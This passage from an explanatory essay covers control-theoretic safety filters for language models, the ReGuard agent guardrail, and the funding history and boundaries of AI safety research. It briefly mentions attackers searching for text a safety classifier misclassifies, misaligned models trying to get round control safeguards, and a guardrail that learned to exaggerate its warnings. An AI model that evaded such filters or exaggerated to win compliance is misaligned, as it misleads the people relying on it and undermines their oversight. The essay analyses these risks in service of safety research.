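with α between 0 and 1. Suppose b is 0.5 and α is 0.4. The next word must then leave b at 0.3 or more. If the model is choosing between four words, the filter works like this:

| Word | Model's probability | b after the word | Filter | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.10 | Blocks | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0.35 | Allows | 67% |
| C | 15% | 0.60 | Allows | 33% |
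| D | 5% | −0.20 | Blocks | 0% |

A simpler filter that blocked only text outside the safe set would stop D but allow A, which uses up most of the margin in one word. The barrier condition forces the model to change direction earlier, while it still has acceptable ways to continue. In Miyaoka and Inoue's experiment, their filter needed fewer interventions to keep the text within the user's requirements. They point out in their follow-up paper, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), that such a filter can be added without retraining the language model.

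The margin can still shrink at every step. After five words in the example, it may be as low as 0.5 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.04, where even a small error in the score matters. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, therefore require a fixed distance from the edge. With a distance of 0.1, the rule would apply to b − 0.1, so the next word would have to leave b at 0.34 or more, and b could never fall below 0.1. They also calculate how large a disturbance the guarantee can tolerate.

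Other versions intervene in ways that aren't possible with a car. *BarrierSteer* corrects the network's internal activity before the network produces a word. *RBCBF*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats a harmful answer as the result of risk that built up over many words. Its method goes back to an earlier point in the text and continues differently from there.

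A filter is useless if it blocks every word. For the car, this can't happen inside the safe set because full braking is always allowed. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves a similar result for a simplified model of a language model, in which the text changes continuously. If a controller can adjust just the first token (a word or part of a word), any score that meets some mild conditions is a valid barrier function. The drawback is that the proof also applies to scores that measure harm badly.

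### Guardrails that correct an agent

Companies already use *guardrails* with language models, programs that check inputs or outputs and block the ones that look unsafe. Blocking works well for instructions to build a bomb, but badly for an agent that is steering a car towards an obstacle, because the car keeps going if it gets no new command.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces an unsafe action with a better one. The project's two senior researchers, Jaime Fisac and Andrea Bajcsy, had both worked on safety filters for robots. ReGuard extends that work to agents that perceive the world through text.

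ReGuard is a small language model with about a billion parameters. During training, it reads a description of the situation and chooses an action, and a simulator then returns the margin to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Over many trials, the model learns each action's reachability value, which is the smallest future margin if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The training update is nearly the same as the one Fisac and colleagues used for robots in 2019. In use, ReGuard replaces any proposed action whose value isn't above zero, much as the filters for robots do.

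A shopping example shows why a guardrail should account for later steps. Suppose a cart holds items costing $24, $20, $16, $15 and $15, the budget is $50, and the agent has time to remove only two items before checkout. Removing the $24 and $20 items leaves $46, which is $4 under budget, so the value at the start is +4. If the agent removes a $15 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $51, by removing the $24 item. The first removal lowers the total but makes failure unavoidable, and a guardrail that checked only the next total would have approved it.

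### How well ReGuard worked

The first test was a simulated car that had to steer between obstacles using a written description of its surroundings. Each system in the table chose the car's actions itself:

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
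| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the system that had exact positions. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative, because GPT-5 had no training for the task and hardly any time to reason, and much stronger models exist now. When Pandya and colleagues trained a model on single actions but took the safety judgements from the system with exact positions, the model reached the goal 81.9 per cent of the time. This helps to explain ReGuard's success, because the model didn't need to plan ahead itself if its training signal already took the long-term outcome into account.

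The researchers also used ReGuard as a filter around three other language models, without retraining it for each one, and compared it with a version of Llama Guard, an ordinary guardrail. Llama Guard had the fewest failures, but only because the test let it stop the simulation when it detected danger. Llama Guard didn't help the cars reach the goal more often. Giving it a recovery policy made little difference, because it had learned to recognise only actions that cause a crash at the next step, when it was usually too late to steer away.

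The shopping test was much smaller, with eight starting carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of them within the $50 budget, and the three small Llama models each kept four or five.

In the last test, ReGuard gave advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. Used as a filter, it raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the share rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its suggestion in capitals. The researchers supplied the correct steering command in the prompt, so this tested how ReGuard worded the advice, not whether it could work out what to do. The change in wording also suggests that a guardrail rewarded when people obey could learn to exaggerate.

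ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence in its own recovery policy. It flagged as unsafe only 56 per cent of the driving actions from which that policy then failed to save the car. ReGuard also needs a simulator that reliably reports whether an action led to harm. Such simulators exist for driving and shopping tasks, but not for most of the work people give to agents.

### The argument for more control theory

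Some researchers want control theory to have a much larger role. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that much of alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise, and recommends formal control theory to address this. Perrier also argues that researchers have no common way to tell whether two safeguards will work together, and proposes a "stack" of ten layers, from computer hardware up to society. For each layer, researchers would specify what they can measure, what they can change and how this affects the other layers.

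A small example shows how this might work. Let w be the list of a model's parameters, u the change that training makes to them, and y a measure of behaviour, such as toxicity:

w(next) = w − u + noise

y = c·w + noise

The list c gives the effect of each parameter on behaviour. Control engineers solved problems of this form decades ago. One standard method estimates w from noisy measurements of y, and another calculates the updates that keep w and y near their targets with the lowest total penalty. Together, the two methods are provably optimal for this model.

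The example treats the wrong quantity as unknown. A developer can read every parameter of its own model exactly, so it does not need to estimate w. Nobody knows the real counterpart of c, the far more complicated function that connects billions of parameters to behaviour. Interpretability research aims to find at least part of that function. Perrier calls the example a toy and regards interpretability as a complement to control theory, but the example assumes that the function, which is the hardest part to find, is already known.

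Perrier also replies to several objections, including that language models are too large and complicated for control theory. Perrier answers that engineers already use approximate methods for systems they can't model fully, and that even a rough model can give useful limits on risk. This is reasonable, but some control engineers are more cautious. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) also want to bring the two fields together, but they point out that control methods assume explicit equations for the system, which a learned network doesn't provide. They conclude that terms such as "stability" need new definitions before engineers can apply them to AI in general.

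*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) is a survey mostly about using control theory to understand neural networks. In many modern networks, each layer makes a small change to the output of the one before, much as a moving system changes a little at each instant. Training then amounts to choosing the control inputs that steer the system to the desired state.

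One result of this view draws on the study of *consensus*, in which a group of agents, such as drones, gradually agree on a direction. The part of a language model that relates words to each other behaves similarly, and the theory predicts that, under certain conditions, all the words converge to one. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues illustrate this by passing the first sentence of their article repeatedly through GPT-2 XL, an old language model. After four passes, the output was the word "The" repeated.

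Only a short part of the survey is about safety. It describes RLHF as a feedback loop in which the language model is the system being controlled and the reward model supplies the measurement. This description is accurate, but the survey acknowledges that researchers often take this approach without describing it as control. It then covers barrier functions and related filters. The survey's best evidence is that control theory can explain how networks behave, but this does not show that it can make them safe.

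### When the safety score is wrong

Both arguments face the same difficulty. A filter that relies on a learned score can guarantee at most that the score stays on the right side of a threshold. If the score is wrong, harmful text can pass through even though every theorem about the filter still holds.

Errors of this kind are common. In the last round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 86 per cent of test answers as safe or harmful. Suppose a filter with that accuracy for both kinds of answer checks 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. It blocks 86 of the harmful answers and lets 14 through, but it also blocks 1,386 harmless ones. Cutting the number of harmful answers by a factor of about seven is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The filter would do worse against an attacker, who could search for texts that it misclassifies. Researchers on adversarial examples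 had shown how easy such searches can be for images.

Perrier considers a version of this objection, that a model will exploit any flaw in a formal objective, and replies that every optimisation method has this problem and that robust control can plan for the worst case. The first point is right, since ordinary RLHF also relies on a learned score, but the second is incomplete because robust control needs a bound on the error. Engineers can establish one for a car's brakes by testing them, but no one has established one for the difference between a toxicity score and actual harm. The fixed distance that Singh and colleagues add would be enough if the score's error never exceeded it, but their proof doesn't show this. The survey's passage on safety takes the toxicity classifier as given.

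People don't fully agree on the right answer either. The workers for Safe RLHF agreed about safety only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for workers who gave one overall judgement of helpfulness and harm.

The objection is weaker for ReGuard. Its failure set consists of crashes and overspent budgets, which a simulator can measure exactly. The network may still predict these outcomes badly, but researchers can compare its predictions with what happened, which is how Pandya and colleagues found that it was overconfident. The case for control methods is therefore stronger when failure is an event in the world than when it is a property of a text.

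### Control theory and the alignment work of 2026

Most alignment research in 2026 does not use control theory. The links to its main branches vary:

| Branch | Link to control theory |
|---|---|
| Training on human or AI feedback | Mostly shared vocabulary, but Safe RLHF and its successors use constrained optimisation |
| Written specifications of behaviour | None |
| Interpretability | Slight, through filters that act on a network's internal activity |
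| Monitoring | Similar design, usually without a safe set |
| Language models that operate machines | Direct use of safety filters |

Training a language model on feedback is a loop in the everyday sense, like teaching a class, because people or other AI systems judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model in response. It becomes control theory in a stricter sense when researchers use the theory to design the loop, as they did with the changing penalty in Safe RLHF.

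AI laboratories also write long documents describing how their models should behave, including when to refuse a request and how honest to be. In some methods, a model judges answers against such principles. Control theory doesn't help laboratories choose these principles because it takes the specification as given.

Filters such as *BarrierSteer* act on a network's internal activity, so they could benefit from interpretability research. For now they mostly rely on a trained classifier, which can separate safe from unsafe activity even when researchers don't understand what makes it safe or unsafe.

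Monitoring is the method most similar to the safety filter. A monitor reads a model's output, written reasoning or internal activity and raises an alarm, and a person or program then decides what to do. Most monitors look for signs of harm in what the model has already produced. A safety filter also checks whether the system can still get to safety, and has a tested action ready for when it is about to lose that ability. Developers of agents have a practical reason to adopt this part of control theory, because an alarm is of little use once it is too late to recover.

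The phrase "AI control" now also names safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned and tries to get round them.

The most direct use of control theory is in machines that take commands from a language model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of these systems, describes safety filters that check each command before the machine carries it out. It acknowledges that putting a language model in charge gives up formal guarantees that older controllers provide. The filter can restore some of them because it doesn't depend on how the language model works. If a chatbot is driving a car towards a wall, the filter can check each command using only the distance to the wall, the car's speed and its guaranteed braking.

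## Whether funding changed the research or only its label

In 2014 hardly anyone in control theory had used the phrase "AI safety". By 2026 some researchers were using nearly the same equations to stop robots from hitting walls and to stop language models from producing harmful text. Safety funding may have brought the two fields together, but deep learning, self-driving cars and military research on autonomy grew over the same years and could have done so without philanthropic funding.

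### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Papers by funded groups | Groups without safety money | After the funder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding created new work | The problem changes soon after the grant | Little change | The work shrinks |
| Funding renamed existing work | The introduction changes but the theorems don't | Similar theorems under other names | The label goes and the theorems stay |
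| Other causes drove both fields | The problem changes with or without a grant | The same change at about the same time | Little change |

Funding can change the research in some groups and only its label in others. Both can even happen in one group, if a grant leads a student to a new problem while the professor carries on as before.

The cleanest test would compare the later papers of the weakest winners and the strongest losers in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition. If the two sets looked alike, the money probably made little difference to the research. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the evidence has to come from budgets, publication counts and careers.

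### What donors and governments spent

The best-known figures for the early years come from a spreadsheet by Seb Farquhar, whose post *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that organisations working explicitly on the risk from superintelligence spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The post first appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, and AI Impacts republished it, so it is largely a community's count of its own spending. Farquhar thanks people from several of the organisations included. He calculated the company figures by guessing how much time researchers spent on safety and counting $300,000 per full-time researcher.

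Farquhar left out verification and control research "outside the AI Safety community". The spreadsheet includes André Platzer's project on faster proofs, which the Future of Life Institute funded, but not the aircraft proofs that Platzer's group had already done with other funding. This was a practical choice, because budgets in mainstream computer science are hard to collect and the relevance of the work is hard to judge. But the totals cannot show that safety money created research on control, because the spreadsheet counted a control project when a safety donor paid for it, whether or not the money changed the research.

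Government budgets give a sense of what the count omits:

| Programme | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, first round | 2015 | $7.1 million |
| Open Philanthropy, five university grants | 2016–2019 | $10.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy, first two classes of fellows | 2018–2019 | $3.5 million |
| DARPA, Assured Autonomy | 2018–2020 | $58.8 million |
| National Science Foundation (NSF), cyber-physical systems | 2015 only | $34 million |

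DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy program in 2017. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) planned $14.7 million for the program in 2018 and $18 million in 2019. A year later, the agency gave figures of $15.7 million and $17.5 million for those years and requested $25.6 million for 2020. These government figures are budgets and plans, so actual spending may have differed.

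The philanthropic rows total about $21 million, but very little of that went to control. Platzer received $200,000. The two fellows who worked on control and related learning problems, Felix Berkenkamp and Max Simchowitz, together cost about $460,000, assuming each cost the average for their class. Assured Autonomy's three-year budget was nearly 90 times the sum of these awards, or about 28 times if the sum includes Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan's robotics grant.

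NSF's support also began earlier. Its call for the first competition in 2008, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, offered about $30 million. Under its 2013 call, NSF expected to spend about $32 million a year. NSF's largest awards in 2015 could reach $7 million, about as much as the Future of Life Institute's whole first round.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that funders gave $111.2 million for AI safety in 2024, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The total is more than three times what NSF planned to spend on cyber-physical systems in 2021. Safety donors were therefore much better able to redirect whole groups of researchers after turning to language models than when they were paying roboticists.

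### A thousand papers on safe reinforcement learning

If safety grants created the field of safe reinforcement learning, the field should have grown roughly in line with the funding. Brunke and colleagues report that the number of papers rose from tens to over a thousand by 2021. They don't explain how they counted, and a looser search would find more, so the figure is only a rough guide. But even a large error would leave a lot of growth to explain.

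If a paper costs $50,000 in salaries and equipment, the awards to Platzer, Berkenkamp and Simchowitz would pay for about 13 papers, and Levine and Dragan's grant for another 29. Together that is about 4 per cent of a thousand papers. At the same price, Assured Autonomy's budget would pay for nearly 1,200. Much of that budget went to other things, including work by companies, so this comparison shows only that defence funding was large enough to matter.

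Growth in public research budgets can't explain the increase by itself either. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* puts the 2015 budget of NSF's division for intelligent systems at $194.6 million, and says it had grown by an average of about 9 per cent a year over two decades. At that rate a budget takes eight years to double, but the number of papers grew at least tenfold in less time, so most of the new authors must have come from other topics.

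Brunke and colleagues attribute the interest in learning from data partly to the success of machine learning in computer vision and language. They also say physics simulators were important to the progress of reinforcement learning. A group with a simulator can crash a virtual robot thousands of times at almost no cost, so it can start work on safe exploration without owning a robot. These causes explain the growth much better than the grants do.

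Safety money may also have mattered by funding lists of problems and free benchmarks, which cost little to make but can be used by hundreds of other groups. The price-per-paper calculation leaves this out. *Concrete Problems* gave researchers a reason to cite safety, and Safety Gym gave them something to measure. None of the grant totals include OpenAI's spending on Safety Gym. The laboratories probably influenced the vocabulary and experiments of safe reinforcement learning more than philanthropists did through their grants to universities.

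### The same problems under other names

DARPA created Assured Autonomy to make driverless vehicles and drones behave more predictably (DARPA, 2017), not to address superintelligence. It explained that machine learning lacked "the necessary mathematical framework to provide guarantees on correctness", which kept the armed forces from trusting machines that depend on it (DARPA, 2020).

The research topics, however, closely resembled those on a safety agenda. The 2018 budget lists learning methods that account for safety, ways to enforce safety constraints, and tools to prove that systems with learned parts are correct. By 2020 DARPA also wanted monitors to detect when a machine's surroundings differ from its training environment, a difference that *Concrete Problems* had called distributional shift.

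ExecutiveBiz's *Industry-University Research Teams Explore Autonomous Tech Safety Methods Under DARPA Program* reports that Boeing worked with Berkeley in the first phase of the program. One of their test cases was a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera. The researchers used a simulator to find conditions in which the network failed, then retrained it. During this military project, Berkeley was also home to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studied similar failures.

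The 2018 budget describes Assured Autonomy as an outgrowth of DARPA's explainable AI programme, which Open Philanthropy had thought might be connected to AI safety advocacy. If it was, the safety donors influenced control research more than their grants suggest, but this is speculation.

NSF's calls for proposals changed in a similar way. In the summary of *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (2015), NSF asks for systems with "high-confidence or provable behaviors" and doesn't mention machine learning. *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (2021) lists learning for real-time control among the core subjects and includes the question of what verification means for "autonomous systems that learn from their experiences". The planned budget had hardly changed, at $32.4 million, but NSF was paying for a different mix of research and gave the rise of AI as the reason.

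Many researchers made the same move without a safety grant. In 2019 a group of them started the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference, first held at MIT. The editors of its 2020 proceedings included Claire Tomlin and George Pappas, who had spent years working on verifying hybrid systems. Pappas later won an award from the joint NSF and Open Philanthropy programme, which gave the safety label to research close to what he was already doing.

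A typical question at the conference is how much data a controller needs before anyone can trust it. Sarah Dean, Nikolai Matni and colleagues gave an influential answer in 2017 for machines with linear equations of motion. They run experiments, estimate the equations and bound the error, then design a robust controller that works for every machine within that bound. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of experiments.

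In the example of the car and the wall, suppose 25 test stops show that the brakes deliver 6 m/s², give or take 1. The controller can safely assume only 5 m/s², so at 20 m/s it has to start braking 40 m from the wall. After 100 stops the error halves, so the controller can assume 5.5 m/s² and start braking about 36 m from the wall. This is safe learning, though the paper presents it as a problem in control and statistics.

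Control barrier functions also came from publicly funded control research. Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada developed the modern version from 2014, partly with money from NSF's cyber-physical systems programme, and cruise control was one of their first examples. Engineers connected the method to alignment about ten years later, when they used it to filter text from language models.

The years after 2021 provide another test, because Open Philanthropy's request for proposals no longer included safe exploration or robust control. Work on safety filters continued anyway. DARPA's 2022 call, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning*, sought robust and trustworthy AI. A later programme offers up to $2 million per project for AI with strong verification, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. Control research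 didn't depend on philanthropists, so it suffered little visible harm when they withdrew.

Research on how machines learn human values depended much more on safety money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which collects events in the field and sorts them by research direction, finds that value learning "went quiet" as a source of distinct events by 2021. This would be expected if safety money had created the work. But the counts depend on which events the collection includes, and papers on value learning still appear. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also concludes that research directions are more often absorbed into others than abandoned, and training language models on human feedback may have absorbed much of value learning.

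### Eight careers

Researchers' careers can show whether they changed research problems when they received funding, and whether they stayed with the new problem. The middle column covers grants, fellowships and jobs at AI laboratories.

| Researcher | Before | With safety funding | By 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| André Platzer | Proofs about cars and aircraft | A faster prover for the same kind of system | Proofs about moving machines, at Karlsruhe |
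| Felix Berkenkamp | Robots that learn without leaving a safe region | Predictive control with the same aim | Industrial research, having joined Bosch after his doctorate |
| Sergey Levine | Robots that learn from camera images | A plan to study robots with badly specified goals | General-purpose robot models, at a company he co-founded |
| Anca Dragan | Robots that work with people | Machines that are unsure what people want | AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind |
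| Jaime Fisac | Safe sets for drones | Safety filters, at Princeton | Safety filters for robots and language-model agents |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Doctoral study in Percy Liang's group | Certified robustness | Reliability of large models, at Carnegie Mellon |
| Jacob Steinhardt | *Concrete Problems* and certified defences | Robustness and value learning | Tools for understanding AI models, at the nonprofit Transluce |
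| Joshua Achiam | Constrained policy optimisation | Safety Gym, as an OpenAI employee | OpenAI's mission alignment team, which he led from 2024 |

These eight aren't a fair sample. All of them won a competitive award or wrote a well-known paper, and all were still easy to find years later. The table leaves out students who left research, professors whose grants produced little, and people who turned the money down. It also has no comparison group.

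Dragan is the best example of funding that changed the research. She had studied robots working around people, and with support from safety donors she and her colleagues asked whether a machine would let a person switch it off. That was a new problem, and her later job is mainly about alignment. Even in her case the money wasn't the only cause, since Stuart Russell, a senior colleague in her department, had his own reasons to raise the question.

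Platzer and Berkenkamp kept working on their existing problems while they had safety funding. Platzer made the promised connection to AI later, in 2024, when he, Samuel Teuber and Stefan Mitsch published a way to combine proofs about a moving machine with tools that verify neural networks. The proof gives the conditions that a safe controller must meet, and the verifier checks whether the network meets them. This method is close to what the 2015 project's title described, but it came so long after the grant that the spread of neural networks explains it at least as well as the grant does.

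Levine's proposal would also have changed the problem he worked on. He later went back to making robots more capable, so the grant didn't make safety his main subject. Fisac moved to language-model agents after those agents existed, and he applied the same mathematics to them.

Steinhardt and Raghunathan show why the order of events matters. Steinhardt had co-written a safety agenda three years before Open Philanthropy funded his group at Berkeley, so the funder chose someone who already held its views. Raghunathan began research in a group that already had safety money, so she has no earlier work to relabel. A grant that pays for a student's first problem may affect the next thirty years of research. Open Philanthropy wanted this effect most, and a table of established researchers is bound to understate it.

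By 2025 most of the eight worked with large models, including Levine, whose company doesn't present itself as a safety organisation. People moved to large models with and without safety grants. The success of these models explains what they studied in this period better than the funding does, though the funding helps explain which of them called their work safety research.

### Four accounts of where AI safety ends

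Some scholars would object that the causal test assumes a fixed line between safety and other research. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn argued in 1983 that scientists draw such lines themselves and redraw them to suit their interests, a practice he called *boundary work*. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and based on experiment when he competed with the clergy for authority, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he competed with engineers.

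Gieryn described three uses of boundary work: to expand into another group's territory, to shut out rivals, and to protect a profession from outside interference. The Future of Life Institute's first call fits expansion, since it brought respected researchers in verification and robotics under a name that many academics distrusted. Farquhar drew the boundary more narrowly in a spreadsheet two years later. Gieryn's idea explains why a boundary might move when a community's needs change, but it can't show that anyone moved it insincerely. Open Philanthropy said it feared deception by capable systems, which was a substantive reason to favour other research in 2021.

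An engineer might publish a safety filter for delivery drones at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference and never use the phrase "AI safety". On Gieryn's account, whether this is AI safety research depends on who draws the boundary and what they stand to gain from including the engineer.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, on whose work Wang draws, describe AI safety as a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that people enter the field largely through these channels. On this account, the drone engineer is an outsider, even if the filter is useful, because the engineer has never taken part in any of them.

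In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that research should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They point out that many researchers would agree in conversation but use a narrower concept in practice, treating work on bias or privacy as marginal. They object to defining the field by catastrophic risk and to treating it as a branch of safety engineering.

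Their definition includes the drone engineer, if the drone counts as an AI system, and someone who studies discrimination by hiring software. It would also include control theorists, without giving them special standing. The definition is less useful for detecting relabelling because it depends on the researcher's aim. A professor who sincerely adopts the aim of reducing harm from AI can join the field without changing any theorems.

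Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reached a similarly broad conclusion in 2025 after reviewing mostly peer-reviewed papers. They found much work on practical problems such as robustness and interpretability, and argued that AI safety extends older traditions of making technology safe. They worried that tying the field to predictions of human extinction would put off researchers who care about safety but doubt those predictions. The field as they describe it would naturally include control engineers.

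Their findings seem to contradict those of Ahmed and colleagues mainly because the two groups studied different things. A review of peer-reviewed papers will miss much of what a community publishes on forums, and people who publish only in journals won't appear in a study of that community. Neither method is good at finding the drone engineer, whose paper may not contain the terms a reviewer searches for.

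Harding and Kirk-Giannini's disagreement with people who use the term more narrowly is about values, and more data won't settle it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the boundaries of a discipline affect what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom governments consult as experts. In Wang's example from policy, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights drew on conventional safety science, which keeps risk below an acceptable level in normal operation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, mainly addressed mass casualties and other extreme damage. A robust controller fits the first approach well, since its guarantee covers a stated range of conditions. A government that adopted only the second approach would have less reason to consult the controller's designer.

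### The case for a separate field

Open Philanthropy had practical reasons to want a distinct field, such as attracting young researchers and improving the subject's reputation. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". The article also notes that federal agencies have little interest in such research. A student who wanted to study whether a machine might deceive its overseers therefore had few sources of funding besides Open Philanthropy.

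This argument doesn't apply to control theory, which NSF and DARPA already funded and which had its own journals, conferences and professors. A philanthropist who wanted each dollar to support work that wouldn't otherwise happen had good reason to leave control theory to those agencies. Farquhar's account also suggests that the separate field was fragile at first. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows, and DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers.

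Critics reply that the field became too closed. Transformer describes funders, researchers and company staff who live near each other, share friends and sometimes marry. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024, so a few people's opinions can affect much of the field. Many results appear on forums or as preprints, without formal review. The article reports Krueger's list of reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in ordinary venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

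The criticism is more credible because some of it comes from people and outlets that safety funders have supported. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, and Krueger received money from Open Philanthropy's 2021 request. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, offered a reasonable defence, telling Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months, which is a long time when new models appear so often. But publishing faster is less useful if researchers are rediscovering what another field already knows, a complaint that specialists in language processing made about newcomers to interpretability.

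Safe reinforcement learning has a mild example of the same problem. In 2020 Adam Stooke, Achiam and Pieter Abbeel improved the changing penalty from OpenAI's benchmark by turning it into a standard industrial controller. Nicolas Minorsky had analysed that kind of controller in 1922 for steering ships.
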